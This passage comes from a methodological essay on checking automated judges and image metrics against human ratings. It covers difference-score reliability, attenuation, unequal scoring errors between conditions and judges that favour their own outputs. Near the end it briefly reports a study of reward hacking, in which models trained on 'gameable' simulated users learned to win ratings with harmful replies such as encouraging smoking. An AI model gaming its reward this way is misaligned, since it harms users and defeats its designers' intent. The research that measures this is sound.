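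The two results are compatible, because random errors on single reports mostly cancel in an average. Suppose one system is better than another by 0.3 times the standard deviation of the judge's random error on a single comparison. The judge will pick the better system on about 62% of tasks, but its average over 140 tasks will favour the better system more than 99.9% of the time.

Even an evaluator that often disagrees with people on individual pairs can achieve a high correlation over systems. A plain prompt asking a model to judge the reports agreed with people on only 61.2% of pairs, yet its correlation over systems was 93.0%. The full evaluator improved on this prompt by 12 points on pairs but only 3.4 points over systems. Reporting only the system-level figures would make the two methods look almost equally good.

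The 73.5% figure is uncertain. The annotators came from the researchers' own group, and only summary results survive, so nobody can recover the number of pairs, the individual votes or the treatment of ties. In a later blinded pilot with two outside raters and 20 pairs, the evaluator matched the final human labels only 40% of the time. The pilot was small, and it counted a tie as a third possible answer, which makes matching harder. Still, the drop is large, and a bigger blinded study would be more useful than a more precise version of the original figure.

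The right level of comparison depends on the claim. A team that wants to know which drawings elicit the most flattery needs D to agree with the human differences on single drawings. To rank ten models by how much they flatter, it needs to compare the ten average values of D with the ten average human differences. With only one model, there is one average on each side, so the team has to compare the two directly instead of correlating them. Random error lowers the correlation over single drawings even for a judge without systematic faults, as the next section explains.

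An automated measure may agree well with human ratings on individual items and still rank systems poorly. Cheng and colleagues ranked 14 models by caption quality using human comparisons, then ranked them again using each automated measure's choices instead. One of these measures, METEOR, counts the words that a caption shares with a human-written one, allowing for synonyms and different word endings. Another, VDC-Score, turns the human-written caption into questions and has a language model check the answers against the caption being scored.

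| Measure | Matched people on single comparisons | Rho over 14 models | Model pairs in the wrong order, out of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 0.710 | 19 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 | 19 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.890 | 12 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.930 | 9 |
| GPT-4o with a human caption | 62.7% | 0.943 | 7 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's tau values. METEOR's tau was 0.582, for example, so it ordered (1 + 0.582)/2, or 79%, of the 91 model pairs correctly.

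METEOR did slightly better than VDC-Score on single comparisons but put seven more pairs of models in the wrong order. Its errors favoured particular models. Its estimates of models' win rates were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o. More captions would reduce the random part of these errors but not a constant advantage for one model's style.

VDC-Score agreed with human judgments more often than METEOR when the models were far apart in quality (68.7% against 65.7%), but less often when they were close (46.0% against 53.0%). A ranking of models that differ widely in quality depends mostly on the easy comparisons.

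Choosing the longer caption agreed with people more often than either measure did. Any team validating a judge should run this check, since it takes almost no effort and shows how much of the judge's agreement with people could come from length.

### Few systems, outliers and pooled data

Although 14 models is a large number for a validation study, it is too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the models were a random sample of all captioning models, the 95% interval for rho would be roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for METEOR and 0.6 to 0.97 for VDC-Score. Because both measures were tested on the same models, the comparison between them is more precise than these overlapping intervals suggest, but 14 models are still too few to show which measure would rank a new set better.

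With fewer systems, rho can take only a few values. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.943 with six systems and to 0.9 with five. The study by Dai and colleagues has five business tasks, which can be ranked by the scorer's average difference or by how often people preferred the answer with charts. The two rankings differ by one such swap, so rho is 0.9. A random order would match or exceed this rho about 4% of the time. That is encouraging, but five tasks could not provide much stronger evidence even if the rankings matched perfectly.

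A single extreme system can create a high Pearson correlation. Suppose five models have average human differences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the judge's averages are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. Pearson's correlation and Spearman's rho are both zero. Adding a sixth model that flatters everyone, with an average of 2.0 on both measures, raises Pearson's correlation to 0.96 and rho to 0.43, but this shows only that the judge can recognise extreme flattery.

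Rank correlation limits the effect of an outlier but doesn't remove it. In the captioning study, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a rating of 638, far below the next model's 851. Putting it last is enough for a measure to order 13 of the 91 model pairs correctly. Recalculating the correlation with each model left out in turn shows whether the result depends on any single model.

Pooling items from several models or tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose one model flatters a lot and another hardly at all, and the judge's scores reflect this but don't show which drawings produce the most flattery from either model. Within each model, rho is zero. If the team pools the drawings from both models, rho will be clearly positive, but only because the first model's differences are larger on both measures. Readers could mistake this for agreement about the drawings.

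Agrawal and colleagues pooled all ten pairs of their five versions, so their correlations may partly show that FFD separates good models from bad ones. In the activation-steering study described earlier, the 12 values covered steering both towards and away from each behaviour, so part of the scorer's 0.887 correlation could come from telling those two directions apart. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem between tasks by calculating rho separately for each task type.

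Calculating rho separately for each model or task leaves fewer items in each group. A reasonable compromise is to average the separate values and also report each one. Pooling scores from different scales is harder to justify, because a margin of 2 on HPSv3 is not comparable to a margin of 2 from an automated judge, and ranking them in one list would be meaningless.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Tau over systems gives the same penalty for every misordered pair. If people find an average difference of 0.50 for one model and 0.49 for another, the human order is close to random, and reversing it is barely an error. Reversing 0.50 and 0.10 would be much worse.

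Soft pairwise accuracy, which researchers developed for evaluating machine translation, takes this uncertainty into account. For every pair of models X and Y, the team calculates two one-sided p-values for the claim that X has the larger average, one from the human data (p_h) and one from the automated scores (p_m). A value near 0 is strong evidence for X, a value near 1 is strong evidence for Y, and 0.5 favours neither. Then

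SPA = average over all pairs of models of (1 − |p_h − p_m|)

If p_h is 0.55 and p_m is 0.45, the two measures order the models differently, so ordinary pairwise accuracy scores the pair 0. Soft pairwise accuracy scores it 0.90, because neither measure gives much evidence for its ordering. If p_h is 0.02 and p_m is 0.45, the order is the same, but the soft score is only 0.57, because the human ratings give strong evidence of a difference and the judge's scores give very little.

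This measure is a better summary than tau when many models are close together. It still doesn't capture the size of D, since doubling every D leaves the p-values unchanged. Adding the same amount to every model's D also leaves them unchanged, because the amount cancels when the team compares two models. The p-values also depend on the number of items. With very large samples, almost all p-values approach 0 or 1, and the measure becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy.

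### Intervals that resample items

Each of these statistics needs an interval, which the team can get by resampling whole drawings, as described earlier. The team picks 200 drawings at random from its 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates rho, direction agreement and the two averages. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results for each statistic form its interval. With 200 drawings, a rho of 0.5 would have an interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.60.

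Keeping each item together during resampling matters even more when several models answer the same items. Agrawal and colleagues had 610 pairs of videos but only 61 conversations, and each version's score entered four comparisons. Treating the 610 pairs as independent would make the interval too narrow, so the right unit to resample is the conversation.

Huang and colleagues used this approach to test how stable their rankings were. They had three models judge reports by six systems on the same 20 tasks, then resampled the tasks 10,000 times. The top system stayed the same in 93.3% to 99.8% of the resamples, depending on the judge, but the middle ranks were less certain. Rank correlations between judges ranged from 0.714 to 0.943. These figures measure how stable the automated rankings are and how closely the judges agree, but they don't show whether people would rank the systems the same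 way.

The same method can compare two candidate judges. In each resample, the team calculates rho for both judges on the same drawings and subtracts one from the other. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the judge with the higher rho orders the drawings more like people do. This is usually more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because an unusual set of drawings tends to affect both judges similarly.

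Resampling drawings doesn't show what would happen with other models. A team that tests six models on thousands of drawings may get a very narrow interval for those six but still know little about a seventh.

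## Why accurate scores can give unreliable differences

A judge can rate single replies almost exactly as people do and still fail to identify which drawings have the largest differences. These invented ratings show how.

| Drawing | People, A | People, B | Judge, A | Judge, B | Human difference | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Violin | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
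| Lighthouse | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The judge's ratings match the human ratings on six of the eight replies and differ by one point on the other two. The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation between D and the human difference is zero.

The first correlation is high because the drawings differ so much. The barn gets cool comments under both conditions and the lighthouse gets warm ones, and the judge's ratings reflect that. Subtracting one score from the other removes this variation, because it is in both. The judge's errors in the two scores remain, and they are as large as the differences the human raters found. The average D is still correct, at 0.5.

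Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats each score as a true score t plus a random error e. The true score is the average that endless repetitions of the rating would give. Then

D = [t(A) − t(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

Anything that t(A) and t(B) have in common cancels. Independent errors don't cancel, and their variances add.

### The reliability of a difference

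Suppose the judge's ratings have the same variance V under both conditions. Their reliabilities are r_A and r_B, and the ratings under A and B correlate at c across drawings. The variance of D is 2V(1 − c), and V(1 − r_A) + V(1 − r_B) of it is error. That leaves a true variance of V(r_A + r_B − 2c). Dividing this by the total gives the reliability of D:

R_D = (r̄ − c) / (1 − c)

where r̄ is the mean of the two reliabilities. If both are 0.90 and c is 0.80, R_D is 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. Error makes up a tenth of the variation in each set of ratings but half of the variation in D.

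| Correlation between conditions | Reliability of D when both scores have 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0 |

In the last row, the true difference is the same for every drawing, so the D values differ only because of error. *Critique of Difference Scores*, a set of university course notes, derives a special case in which the true score doesn't change and the difference is entirely error.

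A more reliable judge raises R_D less than the formula gives with c held constant, because reducing random error also raises c. Williams and Zimmerman point out in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996) that the quantity to hold constant is the correlation between the true scores, here 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. If the reliabilities rise from 0.90 to 0.95, c therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.84, and R_D becomes 0.68 rather than the 0.75 it would reach if c stayed at 0.80.

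The formula also assumes that the errors under A and B are independent. If the judge rates both replies in one run, a chance event that raises one rating may also raise the other, and the shared part of the error cancels in D. If the errors correlate at 0.5 and the observed c is still 0.80, the true R_D is 0.75 instead of 0.50. Errors can also correlate negatively, for example if a judge that sees both replies tends to rate one too low when it rates the other too high. With the same observed c, an error correlation of −0.5 would reduce R_D from 0.50 to 0.25.

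Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, call scores from the same sitting or observer "linked". Their version of the formula, for equal variances, is

R_D = (r̄ − c_sep) / (1 − c)

where c_sep is the correlation between ratings under A from one run and ratings under B from another. A team can avoid the formula altogether by running the whole comparison twice on the same replies and correlating the two sets of D.

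### The dispute over difference scores

Cronbach and Furby advised researchers interested in gains to "frame their questions in other ways", partly because the largest differences tend to include large random errors. The same problem arises when a team selects pairs by their D. Cronbach and Furby also saw little reason to give the two scores equal weight, when s(A) − 0.7 × s(B), for example, might track the construct better.

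They called the difference between the two means the best available estimate of the average change in a single group measured twice. Their criticism therefore applies to the D of a single drawing and hardly at all to the team's main result of 0.6.

David Rogosa and John Willett replied in 1983 with an algebraic argument and a worked example against the "myth" that differences are always unreliable, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*. Williams and Zimmerman later showed how much the pessimistic textbook tables depend on equal variances. Without that assumption, the formula is

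R_D = (V_A r_A + V_B r_B − 2c√(V_A V_B)) / (V_A + V_B − 2c√(V_A V_B))

If the two reliabilities are equal, R_D is lowest when the variances are also equal. An effective treatment often changes the spread of scores as well as their average. If ratings under A had twice the standard deviation of ratings under B, R_D in the earlier example would be 0.72 instead of 0.50, but D would then mostly repeat the score under A.

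Edwards (1994) answered another defence of difference scores by arguing that the conditions that make differences unreliable, modest reliabilities and positively correlated scores, are common in real research. Both sides accept the algebra and agree that each study has to measure its own reliability. Edwards's point seems more relevant to preference-difference scores, because A and B differ only in a phrase of the prompt, so the two scores for a drawing will usually correlate strongly.

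### Strong average effects that rank items poorly

In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested students on well-known psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, participants press a key to show which way an arrow points. Arrows above and below it point the same way or the opposite way, and opposite arrows slow people down.

In the first group of 47 students, reliability was 0.74 for response times with matching arrows and 0.66 with opposite arrows, but only 0.40 for the difference between the two. The typical error in a person's difference was small, at 15 milliseconds, but people also differed little in how much the opposite arrows slowed them. In another task, which used large letters made up of small ones, the advantage for naming the large letters was highly robust on average, yet its estimated reliability across 40 people was zero.

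Some differences were more reliable than the scores used to compute them. In a second group, the increase in errors caused by opposite arrows had a reliability of 0.72, while the two error rates had reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.58. Errors with matching arrows were rare and varied little, so the difference mainly reflected errors with opposite arrows. Williams and Zimmerman described this case of unequal variances.

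Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains why a strong average effect doesn't imply a reliable ranking, or vice versa. Reliability depends on the ratio of true variation to error, while a test of the average depends on their sum. Greater true variation between items therefore makes the ranking more reliable but the average less precise.

Suppose the true differences for the drawings average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the error in D has a standard deviation of 1. The reliability of D is then 0.04, so the order of the drawings by D is almost all noise. The average D over 200 drawings is still 0.6 ± 0.14, clearly above zero.

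However, low reliability does affect some comparisons of averages. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains that it weakens measured differences between groups, and criticises papers that treat it as a problem only for ranking individuals. The same would apply if the team compared D for portraits with D for landscapes in units of standard deviation.

Better task design can sometimes restore reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports a flanker task with an added manipulation that makes people process the conflicting information. This task gave reliable estimates of individual differences in under 100 trials, whereas Hedge and colleagues had used 240 trials of each type.

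### The same judge on different items

Reliability also depends on which items a team chooses. If the error in D has a standard deviation of 1, then R_D is 0.80 for a set of drawings whose true differences have a standard deviation of 2, 0.50 for a set where that standard deviation is 1, and 0.20 for a set where it is 0.5. The judge is equally accurate on all three sets. Psychologists use the term "range restriction" for the loss of reliability that comes from using similar items.

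*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured the size of this effect for the KR-20 coefficient. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims and decided whether each claim was present. KR-20 measures how consistently the ten yes-or-no verdicts rank the answers. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known.

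The judge got 4.72% of verdicts wrong, and its KR-20 was 0.5223. A judge that made no errors would have had a KR-20 of 0.5231, so 0.52 is not a good measure of the judge.

Zhu then simulated a judge with the same error rate on sets of answers that varied more or less in quality.

| Chance that an answer contains a given claim | Average KR-20 |
|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.01 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.10 |
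| 30% to 70% | 0.32 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.52 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.68 |

A judge with twice the error rate can get almost the same coefficient. KR-20 was 0.451 with 10% errors on the set that ranged from 20% to 80%, and 0.457 with 20% errors on the widest set.

The real judge's errors clustered within answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent and raised its KR-20 to 0.522. If the errors had been independent, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470. Its near-match with the coefficient for the correct verdicts is therefore partly a coincidence, and with only 13 usable questions, the interval for the difference is wide (−0.07 to +0.07). The simulation supports the broader conclusion without relying on that match.

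Zhu uses this result to criticise *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. The paper's coefficient differs from KR-20, but it also falls when the outputs are similar in quality. A fixed threshold could therefore reject a good judge because of the items it rated.

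KR-20 describes single scores, but range restriction is likely to be worse for differences, because the true gaps between two similar prompts often vary little. A study that reports R_D should also give the standard deviation of the human differences and the typical error of D in rating points, so that readers can tell whether a low R_D comes from a noisy judge or from similar items.

### How noise limits the correlation with people

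Random errors in D and in the human difference both lower the correlation between them. If the two sets of errors are independent, they add nothing to the covariance, but they do increase both standard deviations. A measure's true standard deviation is its observed one multiplied by the square root of its reliability. It follows that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_D × R_H)

where R_H is the reliability of the human difference. The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the highest correlation to expect is √(R_D × R_H). With reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, that is √0.30, or about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.45 would look mediocre next to a maximum of 1 but is good next to 0.55. The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for rank correlation. Errors would not be independent if, for example, raters had seen the judge's scores, and the correlation could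 then exceed the limit.

This effect, known as attenuation, also increases the number of items a study needs. Hedge and colleagues calculate that detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes 29 cases if both measures are perfectly reliable, but 84 if both have a reliability of 0.6.

Noise in human ratings shouldn't be used to explain every disagreement with an automated score. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how often automated measures and human ratings disagreed about which of two translation systems was better. Even a measure that always picked the truly better system would have disagreed with the human result for about 5% of pairs. BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, disagreed for 10.2%, and its own bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of that. Each system's score was averaged over many translations,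 so noise mattered less than it does for single drawings.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(R_D × R_H), called the correction for attenuation, estimates the true correlation. With the reliabilities above, an observed 0.40 would become 0.73. In Hedge and colleagues' data, the correction raised the correlation between two tests of the ability to stop a response from 0.52 to 0.90.

The correction is unstable in small samples because the reliabilities are estimates. The flanker difference had an estimated reliability of 0.40, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.61. Suppose a D with that reliability correlates at 0.35 with a human difference whose reliability is 0.60. The corrected correlation is 0.71, but it would be 0.58 at the top of the interval and an impossible 1.30 at the bottom. Hedge and colleagues present their corrected values only as an illustration.

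The corrected correlation estimates how well a noise-free judge would match noise-free human ratings, but anyone who uses the present D to choose individual drawings is using noisy scores. A team should therefore report the uncorrected correlation as well. To get a confidence interval, it can resample whole drawings and recalculate the correlation, both reliabilities and the correction each time.

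### Repeated runs and more raters

A more dependable approach is to reduce noise by averaging. Suppose D has a reliability of 0.50 with one judge run, the human difference has a reliability of 0.60 with three raters, and errors are independent between runs and between raters. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives these limits for the 200 pairs, with costs based on the earlier prices.

| Ratings | R_D | R_H | Highest correlation to expect | Added cost |
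|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge run, 3 raters | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | None |
| 4 judge runs, 3 raters | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | $20 |
| 1 judge run, 6 raters | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 | $240 |
| 4 judge runs, 6 raters | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | $260 |

Extra judge runs are the better use of money at first, but with three raters the limit cannot exceed √0.60, or 0.77, however many runs are added. A team that validates an average of four runs must also use four runs on all 2,000 drawings, which would cost $272 instead of $68. In psychology, *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* similarly found, using data from more than 250 people, that reliability improved with the number of trials.

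The benefit of the extra runs depends on how much the judge's scores vary between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older, small models score the same responses 50 times. A single run had a reliability of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, 44.7% of the variation in scores was noise between runs, and the average gaps between competing responses were 0.19 to 0.36 points. If GPT-4.1-mini's scores for two competing responses correlated at 0.6, a single run would give D a reliability of about 0.44, and five runs would raise it to 0.80.

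Other judges' scores barely vary from run to run. In a pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores in two runs. Running such a judge more times adds no new information.

Zhu recommends rewording the judge's instructions instead, because a study normally uses one wording and its results may depend on which one. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. When Zhu simulated three-wording studies of a judge whose scores never varied under a fixed wording, the reliability estimates averaged 0.87, but the middle 90% ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Averaging over more wordings would reduce only the errors that depend on wording.

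## Scoring errors that differ between the two conditions

Repeated runs and extra raters reduce random error, but not errors a judge makes consistently. A consistent error cancels out of a difference only if it is equal in both conditions. If the judge rates every reply 0.4 points warmer than people do, both of its averages are 0.4 too high, and subtracting one from the other removes the excess.

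The signed error b is the average of the judge's rating minus the human rating within one condition, with its direction kept. The judge's average under A equals the human average plus b_A, and its average under B equals the human average plus b_B. Subtracting one from the other gives

automated difference − human difference = b_A − b_B

Suppose the judge's averages on the 200 rated pairs are 5.4 under A and 4.8 under B, and the human averages are 5.0 and 4.6. Then b_A is 0.4, b_B is 0.2, and the judge's difference of 0.6 is 0.2 larger than the human difference of 0.4.

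Scoring errors that differ between the two conditions can cancel completely in the average error over both. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on language models as stand-ins for experimental participants, describes a case in which a model's answers are δ/2 too high for one group and δ/2 too low for the other. The overall error is zero, but the measured difference between the groups is off by δ. A warmth judge with errors of +0.3 and −0.3 would match the overall human average exactly but give a D of 0.6 where people saw no difference.

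### Yes-or-no labels

Many scorers label each output as having or lacking a property, such as an unsupported claim, and the study compares the share labeled as having it under A and B. Let p be the share of outputs in a condition that have the property according to the reference raters. The false-positive rate f is the share of outputs without the property that the scorer labels as having it. The false-negative rate m is the share of outputs with the property that the scorer labels as lacking it.

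The scorer's positive labels are then (1 − m)p correct ones plus f(1 − p) false ones. Subtracting the true share p leaves the signed error:

b = f(1 − p) − mp

Even if f and m are the same under both conditions, b usually differs, because it also depends on p. In this example, the scorer has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20% throughout.

| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
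| True share | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Correct positive labels | 40% | 16% | |
| False positive labels | 5% | 8% | |
| Share reported by the scorer | 45% | 24% | 21 points |
| Signed error | −5 points | +4 points | −9 points |

Condition A has more true cases for the scorer to miss and fewer other outputs for it to mislabel. If the scorer's error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − m, where f is the false-positive rate and m is the miss rate. Here, that factor is 0.7. If the scorer does better than guessing, these errors shrink the difference but cannot reverse it or create one where none exists.

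Unequal error rates can create aSpurious difference between conditions, as Schultzberg noted. If the true share is 20% under both conditions and the false-negative rates are equal, but the false-positive rate is 25% under A and 10% under B, the measured shares will differ by 12 percentage points. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification, and Crayton traces its analysis to a 1954 paper by Irwin Bross.

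### Crayton's three audits

Crayton measured these errors in the study of invented films, cities and scientists. Six language models answered 180 questions under six kinds of prompt. The scorer used fixed rules to label the clear answers and a judge built on DeepSeek V4 Pro to label the ambiguous ones. No human raters took part. Two other language models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, provided reference labels without seeing the hypotheses or the scorer's labels.

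| Audit | Responses | How Crayton chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 550 | Many answers to high-pressure prompts and many ambiguous answers |
| Balanced | 288 | 48 for each kind of prompt, 8 of them from each model |
| Matched | 1,200 | 300 combinations of model and question, each under four prompts |

The same scorer had an F1 of 0.669 on the hard cases and 0.916 in the balanced audit. For a prompt called "Authority", 63% of the scorer's positive labels were right among the hard cases and 97% in the balanced audit. Auditing difficult answers is a good way to find failures, but it does not estimate the error rates in the full study.

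In the balanced audit, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for the "Soft cue" prompt (1 of 38 responses) to 33.3% for the "Spontaneous" prompt (7 of 21). The signed errors were −4.2 and +14.6 percentage points, respectively, so comparing the two prompts would give a difference of 54 points with the scorer's labels and 35 with the reference labels.

F1 does not reveal this difference. Calculated separately for each prompt from the audit's counts, it is 0.89 for "Spontaneous" and 0.78 for "Soft cue", even though "Spontaneous" has a much larger signed error. False positives and false negatives lower F1 equally, but they offset each other in the signed error. These counts are small, however, and a test across all six prompts could not rule out equal false-positive rates (p = 0.11).

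The matched audit provides stronger evidence, because it compares prompts on the same questions and models. The differences below are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Scorer | First reference | Second reference | Scorer minus first reference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told it is certain, against neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
| Confident claim that the thing exists, against neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 | +10.7 | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
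| The same claim, against an instruction to assume existence | −16.3 | −16.7 | −19.0 | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

No comparison reversed sign, but the first no longer counts as a finding because the interval around its 2.3-point rise, −3.2 to 7.8, includes zero. Changing seven of the 600 labels would erase the rise. Both reference models gave 2.3 points, which makes this comparison the best-supported case of distortion in the study.

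The second comparison is less clear because the second reference model's difference of 10.7 is almost the same as the scorer's. The apparent excess of 4.3 points may therefore be partly the first reference model's error. However, two language models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not guarantee that people would agree with them.

When a scorer combines rules with a judge, its error can also differ between conditions because the judge scores a larger share of answers in one than in the other. Suppose the judge overstates the share of unsupported claims by 10 points and the rules overstate it by 2, under every prompt. If 60% of answers go to the judge under A and 20% under B, the scorer overstates the share by 6.8 points under A and 3.6 under B. The measured difference, A minus B, is then 3.2 points too large, even though the judge's error and the rules' error are each the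 same in both conditions.

### Judges that favour related models

If conditions A and B are two different models, a judge related to one of them may favour it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated this preference from other errors with a regression. In simplified form, it is

judge's rating = δ + k × human rating + γ

where γ applies only to the judge's own outputs. The constant δ cancels in D, and k rescales the human difference. If the judge wrote the outputs under A but not those under B, γ is added to D in full.

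Estimating γ requires human ratings or some other independent reference, because a judge that rates its own outputs highly may simply write better ones. The researchers collected three human ratings on each quality for 5,364 text outputs from nine models, which also served as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but about as large as a 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could change which of the two ranked higher. The human ratings were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, and the researchers acknowledge that this can inflate γ if the ratings miss real differences in quality.

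Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested multimodal judges for the same preference. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 photographs, then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores. The researchers standardised each judge's average scores to remove differences in strictness, then standardised the scores each model's captions had received from the 12 judges. A positive result for a model's own captions means that the model rated them more favourably than the judges did on average.

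All 12 models had positive self-preference scores, both with and without reference captions. With reference captions, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, and GPT-4o scored 0.55. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most judges marked the caption down, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.0, above the 0.76 it averaged for its own captions.

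These self-preference scores are in standard deviations, so they show how far a judge's rating is from the others' relative to the spread, not how many points it adds. With 12 judges, the highest possible score is about 3.3, and a judge can come close to it by rating only slightly higher than the other 11 if they nearly agree. The study also had no human ratings of these captions. Even so, 12 positive results out of 12 would be very unlikely if the models had no tendency to favour themselves.

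A judge with a different name may not be independent of the model it scores. Four models in the study, including Molmo-7B-D, are built on Qwen, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models that inherited parts of its training material.

A weighted combination of five judges reduced the self-preference score to 0.15. The combination's rank correlation (tau-b) with human ratings was about the same as GPT-4o's on one set of captions (0.564 against 0.561) and slightly lower on another (0.590 against 0.615).

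A team cannot assume that its judge shows self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a study in which 20 text judges compared outputs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own outputs and nine disfavoured them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. This separates self-preference from tastes that all judges share. But for D, a taste that judges share and people lack is just as much of an error, so the team needs the excess over people before that subtraction.

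In the drawing study, one model writes both replies, so any self-preference should raise both scores by about the same amount and mostly cancel. It could still distort D if one prompt made the replies sound less like the judge's own writing.

### Typical images and moved objects

Image metrics can score typical-looking pictures above pictures that match the prompt. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this with pairs of generated images. In one pair, the prompt described an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but its branch does not match the prompt.

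Six people judged which image in each of 900 such pairs better matched the prompt, with a mean kappa of 0.68 between annotators. The table shows how often people and four automated scorers chose the correct image.

| | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| VQAScore | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |

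CLIPScore and PickScore did much worse than guessing, which means they systematically scored the typical image higher. The result for GPT-5 is harder to interpret because the study counted equal ratings as failures. GPT-5 rated each image on a four-point scale, so many of its failures may be ties.

A metric that the researchers trained on similar pairs chose the correct image 91% to 98% of the time. For objects, it matched the answer key 98% of the time, compared with 82% for the human majority. This gap is a reason to test the metric against human choices before using it in place of human raters.

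The researchers deliberately chose pairs in which the more typical image was the less correct one, so these metrics would do better on ordinary images. The error affects D when one condition produces more typical images than the other. If a new version of an image generator draws cats where the old one drew a wider range of animals, CLIPScore could give the new version a higher score even if people thought both followed the prompt equally well. In the pairs showing people, the typical image matched a social stereotype. Researchers studying favouritism between social groups could therefore mistake the metric's bias for the generator's.

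Metrics can also respond to changes that people consider irrelevant. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) scored captions with five metrics, including CLIPScore and a GPT-5 judge, before and after altering the image or the wording.

| Change | Typical change in score |
|---|---|
| Flipping the image top to bottom | 6% to 8% higher |
| Moving the main object from top left to bottom right | 7% to 9% higher |
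| Rotating the image by 10 degrees | 4% to 6% |
| Adding "African" to the caption (CLIPScore) | About 7% lower |
| Adding "American" or "European" to the caption (CLIPScore) | About 1% higher |

Three annotators compared the two versions of each of 480 items, and a majority judged them equally good for 96.6% of the items. The difference in human ratings is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the change in score comes from the difference in scoring error between the two conditions, b_A − b_B. Blurring the image changed the scores much less than moving the object did, so lost detail is unlikely to explain the change.

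These shifts cancel if both conditions use the same image in the same position, but not in a study of whether models describe upside-down photographs worse than upright ones. There, the metric would raise scores in the upside-down condition by several percent, which could easily decide a close comparison. When two captioning systems differed by 0.7% on average, moving the object changed which one CLIPScore scored higher in about 36% of cases.

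The wording results are especially relevant to studies of cultural bias. CLIPScore gave "African bed" and "American bed" different scores for the same picture, although nothing in the picture supported either adjective.

### The argument that a constant offset cancels

Researchers who find that their judge's ratings are too low or too high sometimes argue that the error cancels when they subtract one condition's average from the other's. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) make this argument in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, a study of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high ratings in ways its designers did not intend. They trained 11 language models to please simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful responses such as encouragement to start smoking. A judge built on GPT-4.1 mini rated the harmfulness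 of each response, and the study's main measure was the average rating for gameable users minus the average for the others.

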